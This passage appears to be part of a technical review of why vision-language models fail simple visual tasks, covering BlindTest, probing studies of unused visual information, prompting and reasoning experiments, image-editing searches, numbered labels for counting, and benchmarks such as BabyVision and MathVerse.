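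The experiments that spread out the letters or circles provide better evidence. The 72-billion-parameter model reached 72% on both tasks, and the smallest model stayed far behind. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the language model may work as an extension of the vision encoder, processing the image further before it answers. However, a tenfold increase in size, which helped with separate shapes, did not help with the original overlapping circles. Both larger models scored exactly 20.00% on those, the score for giving the same number every time.

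The comparison also assumes that the three encoders are identical. If the developers adjusted the encoder's weights while training each model, the encoders share a design but may preserve different details.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency with *VisOnlyQA*, a broader test that asks about lengths, angles, areas and shapes in geometric figures, charts, chemical structures and 3D scenes. It has 900 questions about figures from existing datasets and 700 about computer-generated ones. The questions need little reasoning or knowledge, and people answered about 94% of them correctly. Among models with the same encoder, those with larger language models did better, which led Kamoi and colleagues to suspect a bottleneck in how the language model processes the encoder's output.

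Increasing model size helped much more on some tasks than on others. On the existing figures, where guessing would score 34.2%, Qwen2-VL averaged 32.3% with 2 billion parameters, 38.9% with 7 billion and 44.4% with 72 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on reading values from charts rose from 27% to 53%, while accuracy on whether a figure contained a particular triangle went from 43% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 questions per task, small differences mean little, but the gain on charts is clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 23 models, scored 79.0% on the existing figures and 55.4% on the generated ones.

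### Details with and without a name

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a VLM handles a visual detail well if it can turn the detail into a word. For example, a model that has to find a bicycle pedal in a second photograph can use the word "pedal" to find it. The joint between two tubes of the frame has no common name, so the model would have to compare how places in the two photographs look, which it does poorly.

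Each item in their test has two images. The first shows a point or shape labelled REF, and the second shows four candidates labelled A to D, one of which matches REF. The researchers sorted more than 23,000 questions about photographs by whether the marked point had a well-known name. When allowed to reason in writing, Qwen3-VL-8B got 65.3% right for named points and 47.9% for unnamed ones.

They compared the model's written answers with a readout of its internal vectors. For each layer of the language model, a program measures how similar the vectors at REF are to those at each candidate and picks the closest match. The readout needs no training, and the researchers report the result from the best layer. On the photographs, the readout beat the written answers by 3.3 points for named points and 13.7 for unnamed ones.

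Photographs differ in many ways besides names, so Shahgir and colleagues also used drawings. Half the test had ten common shapes, such as stars and circles. The other half had "squiggles", closed curves that a program draws through random points. These are the scores when the models answered immediately, without written reasoning:

| | Common shapes: answer | Common shapes: readout | Squiggles: answer | Squiggles: readout |
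|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1% | 100% | 29.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.5% | 100% | 48.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7% | 100% | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.6% | 98.9% | 30.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.7% | 98.5% | 40.2% | 89.3% |

All five models did much better on common shapes than on squiggles. But the readout also scored lower on squiggles, so they are harder to tell apart, and the lack of a name may not be the only difference. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap between answer and readout was about 46 points for common shapes and about 45 for squiggles. Names closed the gap only when the model could write them down. With written reasoning, it reached 97.3% on common shapes but stayed below 30% on squiggles.

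The researchers looked for names inside the models with a method called the logit lens. A language model produces its next word by converting its final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer to find the highest-scoring word there. In Gemma 3 12B, the results for part of a star were unrelated words such as "and" up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and "star" at about layer 34. For a squiggle, one result was "legs".

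Each shape covers several image tokens, so it produces a set of words. Shahgir and colleagues measured the distance between two shapes' sets as the share of words that appear in only one of them. If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "line" and another gives "circle", "round" and "line", four of the five words are not shared, so the distance is 0.8. Common shapes had larger distances than squiggles, as the naming account predicts. This is modest support because a method that outputs words will naturally find fewer distinctive ones for shapes that have no name.

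Teaching the models new names is a stronger test. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name individual squiggles, using exercises that never asked them to match shapes between two images. They then gave them the matching task:

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
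| Ordinary objects, such as "cup" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped. When Qwen3-VL-2B reasoned in writing, it used the names directly, noting for example that REF and one of the candidates were both a "brick". Learning the names also required the models to tell the squiggles apart, so some of the gain may have come from better perception. A control group that learned to distinguish the squiggles without naming them would separate the two effects. The names that worked best differed between the two models, and Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in a name may matter. Training directly on the matching task worked even better than teaching names, including on shapes the models had never seen.

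The naming account needs some adjustment to cover BlindTest, because the circles, squares and letters in the test all have names. The detail without a convenient word is usually an exact position, such as where an oval sits in a row of letters or how two outlines cross. A name can also lead to a wrong answer, as seems to have happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Olympic logo.

### Where the information stops

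The readout in Shahgir and colleagues' study has an advantage over the model, because the program gives it the positions of REF and the candidates. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, repeated the matching task with a fairer comparison, in which a probe received only the vector at the position where the model writes its answer. Zhang also recalibrated the models' answers, because a model biased towards one letter, such as B, can score badly even if it has most of the right information.

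In Zhang's version, the first image contains the same four shapes as the second, so the model must use the REF label to identify which one to match. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 41% of the squiggles correctly. The probe at the answer position was right 64% of the time, and a readout given the locations was right every time. But that readout was already nearly perfect at the encoder's output, because the matching shapes are identical copies. Its success therefore shows that the pixels match but gives little evidence of what the model has computed.

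After recalibration, the answer-position probe scored 21.3 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on squiggles and 19.0 points higher on nameable shapes. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so names made no clear difference to the gap. Names did help the model answer, since it got 63% right on nameable shapes. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap was 6.0 points on squiggles and close to zero on nameable shapes, so names may have affected the gap in the smaller model.

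Qwen3-VL-8B could also usually name the shape marked REF when the shapes were nameable, and it could always find the letter next to a shape it was given by name. Doing these two halves of the task separately would give about 82% correct answers, but the model got 63% right when it had to combine them.

When the models compared identical copies, the result of the comparison reached the answer position, but the models did not use it. Information was lost earlier when they had to match the same part on two different objects, such as the pedals of two bicycles. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% on this task, and the answer-position probe did no better. A readout from the relevant image regions beat that probe by 16 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 26 in InternVL3.5-8B and 14 in Gemma 3 12B, so the image tokens contained information that did not reach the answer position.

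Several controls support these measurements. When Zhang replaced both images with plain grey, the probe scored at most 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The drawn labels alone sometimes helped the region readout, so Zhang used unlabelled images for that comparison.

Zhang also tested whether the signal found by the answer-position probe affects what the model writes. Removing the signal, or making it two to four times stronger, changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. This was true even when the task was to match points between two views of the same scene, which Qwen3-VL-8B mostly got right. The models must therefore have reached those answers in some other way, and the probe's score does not measure how much their accuracy would improve if they made better use of their own vectors.

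The comparison depends on a small group of attention heads. Zhang found 32 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Stopping them from carrying information from the first image to the second lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24 points in InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking random sets of heads in the same layers usually had a smaller effect.

BlindTest's probes can show that information about a gap or a crossing enters the language model, but not how far through the model it is preserved. Running a probe at the answer position on the two-circle drawings would show whether the model loses the information about the gap before that point or still has it and answers wrongly.

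### How often the evidence is there

Veikherman and colleagues estimated what share of a model's errors occur even though the image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, and gave the models a list of possible answers.

Their probe also uses the logit lens. At each layer, it counts how many of the wrong answers rank below the right one at the image tokens covering the object. If the object is a yellow car, "yellow" should outrank "red" and "blue". A simple classifier uses the results from all layers to determine whether the evidence is present, and another probe checks that the model has located the object. Together, the two probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

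A probe can claim to find evidence that is not there, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and measured how often the probe then reported that evidence was missing. They assumed that it would do so at least as often when the evidence was truly absent. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and n the share after adding noise. Then

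share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m / n

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that n is about 69%. Evidence can therefore be missing in at most about 22.5% of the errors (0.156 / 0.69). The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The result depends on the assumption about n. If the probe recognised missing evidence only half the time, the bounds would fall to about 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. Most of LLaVA's errors would still involve unused evidence, but the same would no longer be certain for Qwen.

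Some errors may also be disagreements about labels. To shorten the list of answers, the researchers counted beige and cream as white, and octagonal as triangular. A model that answers "brown" for a beige sofa gets no credit, and a probe trained on the same labels may find evidence for "white". Such cases would count as unused evidence even though the model had perceived the sofa correctly.

The models in this study often failed to use the visual evidence, even though all the answers were ordinary words, which they should have handled well if the naming account were the full explanation. A missing name can therefore be only one of the reasons language models fail to use visual information. The study does not cover narrow gaps, crossings or counts, and a probe that looks for words would be poorly suited to most of them.

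### Errors that begin in the encoder

Veikherman and colleagues themselves estimate that 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's occur without detectable evidence in the image tokens. If the lower bounds are closer to the truth, those shares could be as high as 22.5% and 39.0%. A better language model could not reliably correct these errors, because the information it needs would be missing.

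Shahgir and colleagues also used the matching task on computer-generated faces of celebrities and invented strangers. On strangers, Gemma 3 12B answered 36.5% correctly and the readout from its vectors reached only 42.1%, so Gemma would gain less than 6 points if it did as well as the readout. The same readout reached 71 to 74% on Qwen3-VL models, which suggests that Gemma's vectors preserve less of what distinguishes one face from another.

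The photographs of objects give a similar result. For unnamed points, the readout from Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong 38% of the time, while its accuracy differed from that of the model's answers by only 13.7 percentage points. However, the readout is not a strict upper limit. After learning ordinary names for the squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 86.0%, well above the readout's 74.2% before training. A similarity measure may therefore miss some information that is present.

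The encoder could still be making errors on the BlindTest tasks that have no probe results, such as the circled letters and the interlocking pentagons, where several outlines can fall within a few patches. The earlier probes of coloured grids make it plausible that the encoder loses some information on these tasks.

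## What longer reasoning, marked-up images and training change

If the encoder discards a detail, neither prompting nor reasoning can recover it. So if a model stops making an error when only the prompt or the reasoning changes, the error must have had another cause. Edited images and extra training give less direct evidence, because they can also change what the model perceives.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

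Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the two-circle test. In "meta-prompting", they told the model to describe the image in detail before answering, and in the "2-shot" prompt, they included two example images with their correct answers.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 91.66% | 72.69% |
| Description first | 90.53% | 65.62% |
| Two worked examples | 77.93% | 68.00% |

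Neither prompt helped. The researchers suggest that the models already understood the questions and were limited by their vision. They say step-by-step prompts did not help either, but give no figures for them.

The comparison is rough because the original scores come from the earlier set of 672 drawings and average the questions about touching and overlapping, while the only new prompt the paper prints asks just about overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet originally scored 88.83% on the overlap question alone, so describing the image first may even have helped it slightly.

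The examples themselves may have hurt performance. Two images cannot illustrate all three cases (overlapping, just touching and apart). Always answering "No" to the overlap question would have scored 78.57% on this set, about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with the examples. The failure of these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the models could not see the gap.

### Early reasoning models

The latest version of the paper also covers models that write out long reasoning before answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking averaged 71.59% on BlindTest, compared with 72.75% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. QVQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored 11.65 points lower than Qwen2-VL.

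Most of the small gap between the Gemini models comes from the crossing-lines task, where the reasoning version scored 7.94 points lower. If these averages cover the same eight scores as the paper's other averages, that task accounts for about 1 point of the 1.16-point gap, and the two models were practically level on everything else.

QVQ's larger deficit is harder to interpret. A reasoning model is trained differently from its ordinary counterpart, and that training may make it worse at perceiving shapes, however long it reasons. Turning reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner test, and doing so made no clear difference to the counts for the knot diagrams described earlier.

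### More reasoning on long paths

TraversalBench, in which a model lists the markers along a winding line, gives a clearer result. Petrova and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, which used no reasoning tokens, with GPT-5.4 Pro, which used 2,334 on average. They chose 480 hard images with at least six crossings and no distracting grey lines. GPT-5.4 listed the whole path correctly for 47.3% of these images and GPT-5.4 Pro for 57.5%.

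GPT-5.4 Pro gave a final answer for only 60.4% of the images, but 95.2% of those answers were correct. The answer rate fell as the paths grew longer:

| Markers on the path | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 84.4% | 97.0% | 82% |
| 15 | 51.9% | 92.8% | 48% |
| 17 | 45.0% | 94.4% | 42% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 can't be explained only by which images it answered, though its 95.2% accuracy could be inflated if those were mainly the easier ones. The percentages correspond to 290 answers, 276 of them correct, while GPT-5.4 was right on 227 of all 480 images. Even if all 227 were among the 290 that GPT-5.4 Pro answered, GPT-5.4 would have been right on only 78% of them. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore solved at least 49 paths that GPT-5.4 got wrong.

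If the two models take in images in the same way, GPT-5.4 also received the information needed to follow those 49 paths but failed to use it. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. Petrova and colleagues attribute the missing answers partly to the limit on reasoning, but do not know how many tokens the model would have needed to finish or whether it would then have been right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with more reasoning. It averaged 663 reasoning tokens at its low setting and 1,527 at its automatic setting. With the extra tokens, exact match fell by about a point, which may be noise, and token accuracy fell by almost 3 points.

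Unfinished answers could also explain part of this fall. A missing answer would count as an error from the first marker on, and the model would be most likely to reach its output limit on complicated paths. On paths with crossings, the automatic setting was already less accurate before the first crossing (96.1% against 98.5%), while both settings scored 98.8% on equally long stretches of uncrossed paths. Petrova and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning helps only as long as the model keeps referring to the image.

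The earlier matching test fits their view, since written reasoning helped one small model with common shapes but not with nameless squiggles.

### A search for helpful edits

*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* presents SEVEX, a program that searches for changes to the image and prompt that raise a model's score. SEVEX gets an idea in plain words from a language model, such as cropping the picture or drawing guide lines on it. It turns the idea into code, tries it on 30 images and analyses the mistakes to guide the next idea. After 50 rounds, the researchers tested the best version on images the search had not used.

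They ran the search separately for three models. These are the results on BlindTest's crossing lines when each model also tried the prompts found for the others:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and question | 73.0% | 66.3% | 8.2% |
| Worked examples (found with Gemini) | 90.5% | 82.9% | 59.1% |
| Counting in three overlapping pieces (found with Claude) | 87.9% | 87.8% | 31.0% |
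| Cropping to important regions (found with GPT-4o) | 62.3% | 35.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o's starting score is suspicious because it is far below both chance and the model's score in the original paper. GPT-4o probably often gave impossible numbers or answers that the script could not read, so much of its improvement may come from learning what kind of answer to give.

The other two models started from plausible scores, and worked examples raised both by about 17 points. If a model encodes each image separately, the examples do not change the visual tokens for the drawing it has to judge, so many of the original errors on crossing lines must have arisen after encoding.

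The examples may have helped because the prompts imply that the lines meet, and an example with no crossings would show that zero is a possible answer. The two-circle question offers only "Yes" and "No", so examples add less information about the range of answers, which may be why they didn't help there.

Counting in pieces means each question covers less of the image. The program adds the counts for the first and third pieces and subtracts the count for the second. This works if the second piece is the strip that the other two share, since a crossing in that strip would otherwise be counted twice. The total is normally right only if all three counts are right, which may be why the method helped GPT-4o less than the other models.

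Cropping tests the resolution explanation most directly, because a detail fills more of a cropped image. Cropping helped GPT-4o but made Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 points worse and left Claude Sonnet 4 near chance. If blur were the main problem, it should have helped all three. But a badly chosen crop can cut off one of the crossings, so the result does not rule out a smaller effect of resolution.

The researchers conclude that such prompts rarely transfer between models, but in their own results for this task, both the worked examples and the three pieces improved every model.

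On the other three BlindTest tasks in the study, the gains were mostly smaller:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circled letter | 78.8% → 83.7% | 76.1% → 80.5% | 61.1% → 85.4% |
| Subway map | 60.0% → 62.8% | 59.7% → 60.6% | 49.6% → 61.0% |
| Overlapping shapes | 50.4% → 52.4% | 65.1% → 72.0% | 36.4% → 46.2% |

In the circled-letter task, one prompt crops the image around the target and adds guide lines that help the model tell capitals from lowercase letters. BlindTest's script ignores capitalization, so this study may have scored the task more strictly, and some of the improvement may come from judging case better rather than finding the letter.

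On the subway maps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.0% on the 30 images used for the search but only 62.8% on new ones. Choosing the best of many edits on so few images favours edits that did well by chance. No edit in the search came close to solving path-following or overlapping outlines for this model, so these errors appear more fundamental than those on the crossing lines.

### Code written for each image

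The study compared SEVEX with SketchPad, an older system in which the model writes new image-editing code for every picture. On average, SketchPad lowered the BlindTest scores of all three models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on crossing lines dropped from 73.0% to 33.3%, even though SketchPad used 17 times as many tokens.

The researchers think this happens because a model that misreads the picture also misjudges which tool it needs and cannot tell that the result is wrong. The same weakness may have affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it tried to redraw BlindTest's images in code. But SketchPad raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on the circled letters from 76.1% to 90.7%, compared with 80.5% with SEVEX. The red oval is easy to find, so the model had a reliable place to start.

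These tools crop, draw, detect objects and estimate depth, but none of them directly measures the pixels. A short program could determine whether two coloured discs touch by checking whether their pixels meet. A model that wrote such a program could do very well on the circle task, but its score would then measure its programming ability rather than its visual perception.

### Numbers, shading and grid lines

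Some errors may occur because the model loses track of objects that it sees well enough. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by drawing the same scenes with and without marks to refer to. In their counting task, the model has to count one class of shape, such as parallelograms, in an image of 5 to 47 outlined shapes arranged in rows and columns.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct total number of shapes in 96.5% of the 200 scenes. When shown a single shape cropped from a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to the class being counted 95.9% of the time. Yet it counted the shapes in that class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

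The figures do not establish this, because small error rates add up, as with the knot diagrams. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the model would classify all 19 shapes in an average scene correctly only 45% of the time (0.959 to the power of 19). If it erred only on members of the target class, about three per scene, it would be right 88% of the time. The actual accuracy of 72% lies between these values, so misread shapes could account for anything from under half of the errors to all of them.

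Numbering the shapes gives better evidence on whether models lose track of them. A label such as "(7)" above each shape lets the model keep a list without revealing which shapes belong to the class. The labels raised accuracy by 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by up to 17.5 points for the other four models. Losing track would then explain only about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's errors.

The models' written answers support this explanation. Without labels, GPT-5.4 mini mostly referred to shapes by vague phrases such as "the upper-left one", and in one published example it counted an ellipse twice. With labels, it used the printed numbers in 86% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained less from the labels, often made up its own numbering when the images had none.

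Averaged over the five models, numbering added 11.3 points in this task. Of the marks used as controls, shading the shapes added 1.7 points and grid lines took away 4.1, so extra marks don't help in themselves. Numbering also helped all six Qwen3-VL models tested, which ranged from 2 to 235 billion parameters, by 9.0 to 23.5 points, so a larger language model did not remove the problem. The same effect may explain why BlindTest's grids were so much easier to count with a word in every cell.

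Marking the image helps much less with fine measurement. In another task, models rank shapes of the same kind by size. They ordered two shapes correctly at least 97.5% of the time when the difference in scale was large, but only 67.5 to 82.2% when it was smallest. Shading raised scores on the closest pairs by 1 to 6 points. This failure is closer to the problem with narrow gaps between circles, because the models can identify which two shapes to compare but still judge the difference poorly.

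### Training on the two circles

Training can show whether a model can learn a task that it fails at first. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained the open model Bunny on 100,000 two-circle images, after which it answered as if nearly every pair touched. According to an early version of the paper, they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

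In every run, the loss (the error that training reduces) ended very close to zero. The researchers conclude that Bunny had overfitted, meaning it had learned the training images but not a rule that works on new ones.

That explanation is incomplete. Half of the training answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so a model that ignored the image would have had an average loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on the answer word. A loss near zero means Bunny could tell the training images apart. If it saw each one only once, every image was new when it contributed to the loss, so Bunny must have learned something general.

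The test may then have differed from the training, for example in the wording of the question, the handling of the images or the range of gaps. The early version suggests that fusing image and text sooner may work better, but the team did not train such a model for comparison, so Bunny's failure is not evidence that it would.

### Whether training carries over to new drawings

Some training on shapes has transferred well. The *Euclid* model's training on synthetic diagrams carried over to textbook ones, and training on squiggle matching helped with unfamiliar shapes. But the small model that learned to count stones failed on every number beyond its training range. Training may carry over more easily to new drawings than to answers absent from the training data.

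Another approach is to train models to keep track of positions. Chen and colleagues describe *Thinking with Visual Primitives*, a 2026 technical report from DeepSeek. Its model learned to write points and boxes into its reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They object that the report compares this model with other models, so its advantage could come from different training data or design. Their own numbered scenes avoid this problem because the model stays the same.

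Petrova and colleagues cannot say whether ordinary fine-tuning on crossings would be enough to correct the errors. They think a remedy may need much more such data, as well as training that makes the model keep using the image while it answers. They do not claim that the fault lies in the architecture.

To test whether training on the two-circle task transfers, one could train a model on circles and then ask it about pairs of squares or ellipses with the same gaps. High scores on all three shapes would suggest that the model had learned to judge contact. If it scored well only on circles, it would have learned to handle one program's drawings.

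## Benchmark scores compared with measured perception

High scores on the benchmarks that developers use to compare their models can be misleading. The best known include ChartQA, which has questions about charts, DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, and MMMU, which has 11,500 college-level questions with images from 30 subjects. In 2024, leading models scored around 90% on ChartQA and DocVQA but got many of BlindTest's drawings wrong.

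### Charts, documents and plain drawings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA and 75.36% on BlindTest's line-crossing task. These results are compatible because many chart questions do not depend on where two lines cross. To find the year in which sales peaked, a model has to find the highest point and read the label below it. If the chart prints values next to the points, reading the text may be enough.

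The gap looks even wider for documents, though the comparison exaggerates it. Leading models scored 90% or more on DocVQA, while the four models in BlindTest averaged 34.37% on empty grids. But tables in documents usually contain text, and the models did much better on grids with a word in every cell. Questions about documents also rarely require counting rows. A model can find the total on an invoice by looking for the word "total" and reading the number beside it.

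According to Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but scored about 8 points lower on BlindTest. Almost half of Gemini's lead on BlindTest came from the 120 drawings of nested squares, and GPT-4o was much better at counting overlapping circles. The reversal suggests that BlindTest measures something the other benchmarks don't, but it does not show which model had better vision overall.

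### Answers that do not need the image

A model can also score well on an image benchmark without using the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Pro, given only the text, scored 42.9% on MMMU and beat random guessing by more than 24% on average across six benchmarks.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite this result as showing that 42.9% of MMMU questions do not need their image. That goes too far, because the score includes lucky guesses. If every question had four options and Gemini Pro guessed whenever it could not answer from the text, it would have needed to answer only about 24% of the questions from the text to score 42.9%. But a model with more knowledge might answer more of them this way, so the share of questions that do not need their image could be higher than 24%.

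Some of these answers may come from memory. Sphinx-X-MoE, an open VLM, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, far more than its base language model. If general knowledge explained the score, the base model should have done about as well. The extra training that turned it into a VLM may therefore have included benchmark questions. That training may also have improved the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which would raise the score even if it had memorised none of them.

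The text of a geometry problem can describe much of its diagram. The benchmark MathVerse presents the same problems with different amounts of information in the text. *CapGeo-Bench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 62.2% of these problems from the text alone, but only 58.0% in a version where it had the diagram and needed to get more of the information from it.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tested five models on PhysReason, a collection of physics problems from competitions and entrance exams. The models averaged 28.6% without the diagrams and 28.7% with them. Yet each model failed about a quarter of the problems it had solved from the text once it also received the diagram, so it must have solved about as many that it had failed before. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, but the average score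 would also hide a real effect of the diagrams.

### Objections to BlindTest

BlindTest's questions don't describe the drawing, so a model cannot work out the answer from the text. However, a model that always gives the same answer can still score well on the questions about circles, and the test has other weaknesses as a measure of perception.

Its human score of 100% is an assumption. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) measured human performance on simple visual puzzles. The 16 adults who took the test, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1% overall and only 80% on puzzles that asked them to find identical figures. People evidently make mistakes on easy visual questions, whether through inattention or because a question is unclear.

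BlindTest has no measured human score. This hardly changes the result for 2024, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have been 16 points behind people if they had scored 94%. It matters more for newer models. Qwen reported 96.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, which could be above or below human performance.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Nguyen told TechTalks that the team started with maps and directed graphs, which models read poorly, and then reduced the images to the simplest form that models still read poorly. The team also left out eye charts, partly because GPT-4o already did well on them. An average over tasks chosen this way cannot estimate how well models see simple shapes in general. The 58% average would have been higher if the set had included more images of separated shapes.

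The selection does not undermine the narrower claim that a model can do well on charts and still miscount how many times two lines cross, because one clear case is enough to show this. The drawings also vary in size, line width and spacing, so the errors are not limited to a few images.

The word "blind" in the paper's title is too strong for the data. The models did much better than chance on most tasks, and the spacing and probe experiments are also hard to reconcile with blindness.

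One can reply that users see only the answer, so information in the encoder does not help them if the answer is wrong. Nguyen's practical advice is more modest than the title. He recommends caution in using these models for any task, however simple, on which they have not been thoroughly tested. That advice applies whichever part of the model is at fault.

### BabyVision

BabyVision answers two of the objections because it has a measured human baseline and did not start from tasks that models had failed. Chen and colleagues took their categories from textbooks for children under 12 and from standardised tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 candidate images, discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. The final benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, including mazes, tangled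 lines, shadows to match and stacks of blocks to count.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 49.7%, even though every model ran at its highest reasoning setting. A table that Alibaba Cloud published for its Qwen3.5 models sets the same BabyVision scores beside those on MMMU and on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that people selected because they require the image:

| | MMMU | MMStar | BabyVision |
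|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2% | 83.1% | 49.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.3% | 80.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 77.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.6% | 78.7% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 80.7% | 73.2% | 14.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were half a point apart on MMMU and 15 points apart on BabyVision. Guessing from the text cannot fully explain such differences, because Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% on MMStar, where the questions need the image. It must have extracted a good deal from the pictures, enough to recognise a graph or an organ but not to solve a child's puzzle. Its 14.2% on BabyVision is not far above guessing. About a third of BabyVision's questions are multiple choice, and if they have four options each, a model that guessed on those and failed everything else would score about 9%.

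The line-tracing results varied most. On the Lines Observation task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while eight of the 12 models scored zero. Adults scored 100%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only nine questions, so each question would be worth about 11 percentage points. The same pattern appeared later on TraversalBench, where Gemini and GPT models scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

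Even the best model did not do well on all line tasks. In Connect the Lines, another BabyVision task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%, while adults scored 89.5%. Gemini scored 30.0% on mazes. Chen and colleagues report that models often switch to another line at a crossing, the same error Petrova and colleagues found.

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 20 points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. The three-year-olds averaged only about 40%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, although the researchers write in the abstract that even children of that age solve such tasks "effortlessly".

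Chen and colleagues blame the errors on language. They think a model compresses what it sees into words before it reasons, and loses details such as the exact curve of an edge. To test models that can answer without words, they had three image generators draw the solutions to 280 of the puzzles. The best, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved any maze or connected any set of lines correctly. If words were the only problem, drawing the solutions should have helped. The experiment does not rule out the explanation, though, because image generators have weaknesses of their own and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

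### Correct descriptions in place of images

Another way to separate seeing from reasoning is to give a model a description of the image. If it then solves a problem that it failed with the image, it probably had the necessary knowledge and misread the image.

Li and colleagues tried this on MathVerse with captions written by OpenAI's o3. These are the scores for the version that relies more heavily on the diagram:

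| | Image only | Caption only | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.0% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61.8% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.3% | 63.2% | 60.3% |

Every model improved, and the researchers conclude that perception, not reasoning, is the bottleneck in geometry. The result for o3 does not fit that conclusion well. Because o3 wrote the captions itself, they should not contain anything it had failed to see, yet it scored 9.5 points higher with the caption than with the image. Writing the description first must have helped it use what it had already perceived.

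The largest gains come from another version of MathVerse, in which the question is part of the picture. Adding o3's caption raised Claude Opus 4 from 44.8% to 73.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 8.6% to 66.4%. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored 62.2% from the text of the problems without any diagram, so most of its gain could have come from getting the question in a readable form. On a separate set of diagrams with human descriptions, o3's captions scored only 38.9 out of 100 for spatial relations and 20.4 for numerical ones.

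Jaiswal and colleagues used captions written by people and compared them with captions that each model wrote for itself. Their geometry results, averaged over two benchmarks, are:

| | Image | Model's own caption | Human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.8% | 28.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 30.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 30.3% | 28.3% | 47.3% |
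| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4% | 35.0% | 46.4% |

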